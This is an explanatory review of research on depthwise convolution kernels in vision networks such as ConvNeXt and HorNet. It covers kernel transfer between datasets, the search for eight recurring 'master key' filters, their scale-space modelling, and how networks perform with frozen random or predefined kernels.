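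A ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on the natural classes reached 86.9% accuracy whether it learned its own depthwise kernels or used only frozen copies from a network trained on man-made things. Shuffling the copied kernels across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Using just the kernels from the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, gave 86.9% again, so deep layers evidently don't need spatial kernels of their own.

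For transfers between datasets, the researchers used the smaller ConvNeXt-Femto. They froze all the depthwise kernels learned on one dataset and trained the remaining weights on another. As a self-transfer control, they also froze kernels from a network trained on the target dataset. The table's four right-hand columns give the difference from this control in percentage points.

| Target (training images) | Normal training | Self-transfer | From ImageNet | From Food | From Sketch | From Flowers |
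|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (75,000) | 87.6% | 87.3% | +0.3 | – | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 96.9% | 97.1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Pets (4,000) | 36.3% | 52.4% | +3.6 | +9.5 | +11.5 | −7.2 |
| Flowers (2,000) | 66.0% | 69.1% | +4.1 | +2.5 | +2.3 | – |

Kernels from larger datasets usually worked better, regardless of what the images showed. Kernels from hand-drawn sketches were the best for recognising cat and dog breeds, better than those from ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds. This suggests that the kernels are not specific to their subject. When the researchers transferred kernels from Food to Pets a few layers at a time, accuracy rose until about the eighth layer and then stayed level. With AlexNet in 2014, accuracy had fallen as deeper layers were transferred.

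However, the food classifier scored 8.2 points lower with kernels from the network trained on the 2,000 flower photographs. That network apparently saw too few images to converge on a general set of kernels, which is consistent with the shapeless kernels ConvMixer learns from small datasets. The phrase "regardless of the specific dataset" therefore makes the hypothesis too strong. The evidence supports it only for networks trained on large and varied collections of images.

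Kernels also transferred successfully between architectures. Since the layers of different networks don't line up, Babaiee and colleagues put all the source network's kernels in one list and filled the target network from the start of the list. On Pets, ConvNeXt-Femto reached 56.0% accuracy with kernels from an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-Femto, 67.0% with kernels from ConvNeXt-Tiny, and between 58.8% and 63.3% with kernels from three sizes of HorNet. Kernels from a HorNet trained on food images gave 55.5%, still 3.1 points above the self-transfer control.

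If the spatial kernels are general, the specialisation might be in the pointwise weights. Babaiee and colleagues tested this by freezing the pointwise weights and training the rest, but the control failed. Self-transfer, in which a network keeps its own pointwise weights, lowered accuracy on five of the six datasets, including a drop from 87.6% to 63.6% on Food. The losses reported for pointwise weights from other datasets, between 0.1 and 11.8 points, make sense only as further losses below this control. Subtracting the control, as Yosinski and colleagues did, would attribute most of the loss on Food to co-adaptation and only a few points to specificity, but specificity is hard to measure when a network can't recover its accuracy even with its own weights. The newly trained depthwise kernels were also noisy, which Babaiee and colleagues interpret as a sign that training had not converged.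 The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether channel mixing is general.

### The search for eight kernels

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* claims, much more specifically, that most depthwise kernels are close to one of eight patterns. To find the patterns, Babaiee and colleagues again compressed each 7×7 kernel to a single number, then decoded 50 evenly spaced numbers into candidate patterns. They then replaced every depthwise kernel in a trained ConvNeXtV2-Tiny with its closest approximation of the form $ax+b$, where $x$ is one of the candidates.

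For each kernel $y$ and candidate $x$, the best coefficients have a simple formula. One subtracts the candidate's mean and scales it to length 1, which gives $\hat x$. The approximation is then $a\hat x+b$ with

$$a=\hat x\cdot y,\qquad b=\bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the average weight of $y$. Take a 3×3 kernel with rows (−1, 1, 3), (−2, 1, 4) and (−1, 1, 3), and let the candidates be the edge detectors $V$ and $H$ from the first section. The average weight is 1, so $b=1$. $V$ already has a mean of zero and its length is $\sqrt6$, which gives $a=14/\sqrt6=5.72$, or 2.33 times the original $V$. The approximation therefore has the row (−1.33, 1, 3.33) three times, and accounts for 96% of the variance in the kernel's weights. For $H$, $a$ is zero, because the top and bottom rows cancel. The procedure would replace this kernel with the version based on $V$.

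The coefficient $a$ can be negative, so one pattern also covers its opposite. Adding $b$ to every weight adds $b$ times the sum of the patch to the output, which amounts to a blur. Each replacement is therefore a mixture of one of the candidates and a flat kernel.

The researchers narrowed down the 50 candidates by repeatedly removing the one whose loss hurt accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and fell steeply below eight. They then took the best ten, added four candidates similar to each, and repeated the search, which ended with eight kernels. A separate search on the smaller ConvNeXtV2-Pico produced a similar set.

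The next table gives ImageNet accuracy after they replaced all the depthwise kernels, without any retraining.

| | ConvNeXtV2-Pico | ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | ConvNeXtV2-Huge | HorNet-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise kernels | 2,944 | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original accuracy | 80.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced candidates | 75.0% | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly spaced candidates | 23.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
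| The 8 selected kernels | 73.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random kernels | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

ConvNeXtV2-Huge loses only 3.5 points, although the procedure reduces its 2.4 million depthwise weights to a choice of pattern and two coefficients per kernel. HorNet-Tiny loses 6.3 points, even though the search included no HorNet models.

The random kernels are a weak control. Eight random patterns capture less than a tenth of a typical kernel's variance, so this row mainly confirms that destroying a network's spatial kernels makes it fail. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a better comparison because they come from the same autoencoder and look like real kernels. The ConvNeXtV2 models still fail with them, which suggests that the network needs particular patterns rather than any plausible-looking set.

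The size of the loss doesn't measure how closely the kernels match, though. In the 2024 study, 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny fell into a known group, compared with 82% in ConvNeXtV2-Huge, yet the Tiny network loses nearly twice as much accuracy here. Larger networks may tolerate errors better.

### The eight kernels and scale-space theory

The published weights of the eight kernels are simple. Kernels 1 to 4 each have one large weight, between 0.85 and 0.94, directly below, right of, above or left of the centre, and a smaller negative weight at the centre. They mostly shift a channel by one position. Kernels 5 and 6 are broader detectors of horizontal and vertical change. Kernel 7 has a weight of 0.98 at the centre and no other weight larger than 0.07 in magnitude. Kernel 8 has 0.92 at the centre and about 0.15 at each of its four neighbours. The cosine between kernels 7 and 8 is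 about 0.91, so the eight are not equally distinct.

Tony Lindeberg, a specialist in scale-space theory, analysed these weights with Babaiee and Kiasari in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (September 2025). They asked whether the theory's ideal filters, Gaussians and their derivatives, also describe what deep layers learn.

The analysis treats the absolute weights of each kernel as a distribution over the grid and computes its mean position and variance in each direction. In kernels 1 to 4, the mean lies 0.56 to 0.69 pixels from the centre, close to the half pixel expected for a difference between two neighbouring positions. The variance of kernels 5 and 6 is about twice as large in one direction as in the other, as it is for the first derivative of a Gaussian. None of the eight kernels is noticeably tilted.

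The models of the kernels all start from a version of the Gaussian designed for a pixel grid,

$$T(m,n)=e^{-2s}I_m(s)\,I_n(s),\qquad s=\sigma^2$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the distances from the centre in pixels, $\sigma$ is the width and $I_m$ is a modified Bessel function. Kernel 8 is $T$ itself. Kernels 1 to 4 are differences between neighbouring values of $T$, and kernels 5 and 6 are differences between values two pixels apart. Kernel 7 sharpens the image by subtracting a smoothed second derivative from it. With $\sigma=0.6$, the four nearest neighbours in $T$ have 18% of the central weight. In the learned kernel 8, once one adds 0.04 to every weight to bring the background to zero, they have about 20%.

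The theory also suggests an explanation for the off-centre kernels. Subtracting the difference on one side of a pixel from the difference on the other gives a second derivative, so a network with kernels 1 to 4 can build second derivatives along both axes without a separate kernel for them. It would still lack the mixed derivative needed for second derivatives at other angles, so the paper proposes a ninth kernel to supply it.

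These Gaussian models fit the learned kernels less closely than they appear to. When they replaced the learned kernels in a trained ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, the best set scored 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the eight kernels from the search. The deviations from ideal Gaussian shapes therefore matter to a trained network, even if they look like noise.

### Training around the eight kernels

The differences almost vanish when the rest of the network is trained with the kernels frozen. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXtV2 models on ImageNet with the eight kernels fixed and only the offsets $b$ trainable in the depthwise layers. ConvNeXtV2-Large reached 85.4%, compared with 84.5% for normal training and 85.8% for normal training after a compute-intensive pre-training stage. HorNet-Tiny reached 81.8%, half a percentage point below its usual result.

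*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* repeated the experiment three times on ConvNeXtV2-Tiny. The average accuracy was 82.8% with fully trainable kernels, 82.7% with the eight frozen kernels, and 82.5% with their idealised versions. Making the widths of the idealised kernels trainable raised the last figure only to 82.6%. In the networks built from the eight patterns, each channel got the pattern that best matched the same channel in a fully trained model, and the other weights came from pre-training. The results show that the exact kernel shapes matter little in training, but they do not show that a network could manage without first learning which pattern belongs in which channel.

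On small datasets, the eight frozen kernels outperformed normal training. On Pets, ConvNeXt-Femto reached 66.4% with them, 36.3% with trainable kernels, and 56.0% with frozen kernels from another Femto trained on ImageNet. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that the eight capture fundamental visual patterns. A simpler explanation for why they beat the other Femto's kernels is that they come from a larger model, since the full set of kernels from ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 67.0% on the same task.

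### How well networks do with other frozen kernels

In all the transfer experiments, and in those that train the rest of the network around the eight kernels, the other weights may compensate for spatial kernels that the network would never have learned on its own.

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) tested how well learning either spatial kernels or channel mixing can compensate for leaving the other random. They rebuilt ResNets so that every convolution consisted of a depthwise and a pointwise part, and gave each channel nine spatial kernels. They then froze one part at its random starting weights and trained the other. Networks in which only the pointwise part, which mixes channels, was trained came close to fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Training only the spatial kernels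 gave far worse results. The same was true of ConvMixer, which already uses depthwise convolutions.

The frozen kernels needed some variety. Accuracy dropped sharply when every channel had the same nine random kernels, and fell further with plain averaging kernels. The network failed with kernels that pass each pixel through unchanged, as expected, because nothing then combines neighbouring positions. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that varied random kernels together respond to all spatial frequencies, so the channel mixing can select the useful ones.

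Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain the compensation algebraically. If several kernels $K_j$ act on the same input $X$ and a pointwise layer with weights $W_{i,j}$ follows, then

$$\sum_j W_{i,j}\,(K_j*X)=\Bigl(\sum_j W_{i,j}K_j\Bigr)*X$$

The pointwise layer in effect combines the random kernels into a new one. Nine random 3×3 kernels are enough to build any 3×3 pattern, provided no normalisation or ReLU comes between them and the pointwise layer. On ImageNet, freezing random spatial kernels lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points in networks where a pointwise layer follows each spatial convolution, but by 35 points in ResNet-18, where none does. When Gavrikov and Keuper added such layers to a variant of ResNet-18 with frozen random kernels, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 61.3%. With 64 times as many random kernels to combine, it reached 72.5%, almost the same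 as the 72.6% of the normally trained original.

The argument applies only indirectly to depthwise networks, because each kernel acts on a different channel. The sum is $\sum_j W_{i,j}(K_j*X_j)$, so the kernels can't merge unless the network first copies the same content into several channels. MobileNetV2, a depthwise network with mostly 3×3 kernels, still lost less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 with frozen random kernels, so the trained network compensates in some way.

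Compensation is harder with larger kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the gap between random and learned kernels grew with kernel size, partly because learned kernels vary mainly near the centre, while mixtures of random ones vary equally everywhere. Trockman and colleagues found that frozen random kernels lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses 7×7 kernels, by about 12 points, but random draws from their covariance formula lowered it by less than one. Compensation therefore can't fully explain why kernels could be moved between the man-made and natural networks without loss of accuracy, since arbitrary kernels would presumably have done worse. But any kernels with roughly the right smoothness and concentration at the centre might have done just as well.

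Convolutional networks can also work with hand-picked kernels. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) built a version of ResNet-18 that has the same 16 fixed 3×3 edge detectors in every layer and learns only how to combine their outputs. Each result below is an average over five seeds.

| Dataset | 16 fixed edge kernels | ResNet-18 |
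|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Aircraft | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Cars | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Birds | 53.0% | 58.5% |

The choice of kernels mattered. On Flowers, 16 frozen random kernels gave 74.0%, and training them gave only 74.5%. Training kernels that started as edge detectors gave 80.1%. Edge detectors seem to be a good choice in deep layers as well, although training from a random start didn't produce equally good kernels on this small dataset. Part of the lead over ResNet-18 also depends on a slight blur that Linse and colleagues added to the network's shortcuts. Without it, the fixed-kernel network scored 72.4%. The same blur raised ResNet-18 only from 73.4% to 74.4%.

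### What replacement after training adds

Replacing a network's kernels after training tests which kernels it learns on its own, not just which ones it can use, because the rest of the network can't adapt to the replacements. The pointwise weights of ConvNeXtV2-Huge were trained with its own 49,632 kernels, so the substitutes could work only if they were similar to the originals in the ways that affect the network's performance. The drop in accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8% is therefore stronger evidence for recurring kernels than any of the lossless transfers.

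In the replacement test, Babaiee and colleagues replaced the kernels in all layers at once, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether the approximation is worse in early or late layers. The clustering study partly fills this gap, because most kernels in nearly every layer of ConvNeXtV2-Tiny fell into a known group. All the models in the replacement table were also trained to classify ImageNet, so the test supports convergence across sizes and two architectures, but not across datasets.

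### The same kernel with a different function

Two units in deep layers can have identical spatial kernels and still do different things, because the channels they act on can represent different things.

Linse and colleagues gave two networks the same 16 spatial kernels and trained one on Flowers and the other on Caltech101. Feature visualisation of the Flowers network produced leaf and flower shapes in the deeper layers. The Caltech101 network produced rectangular shapes and, at the output, a motorbike with two wheels and a saddle. The researchers picked these images by hand, but the two networks clearly learned different features, and all of the difference came from the channel mixing and other trained weights.

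In ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, many of the shared kernels barely change their channel. According to the counts in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, 4,176 of the 6,624 kernels match kernel 8 best and another 915 match kernel 7, which together make up 77%. Apart from any blur added by the offset $b$, both patterns mostly pass on the central value, so a unit with such a kernel responds to much the same thing as its input channel. Most of the learning capacity is in the pointwise layers. In the last stage, which has 768 channels, each block has 37,632 depthwise weights and about 4.7 million pointwise weights.
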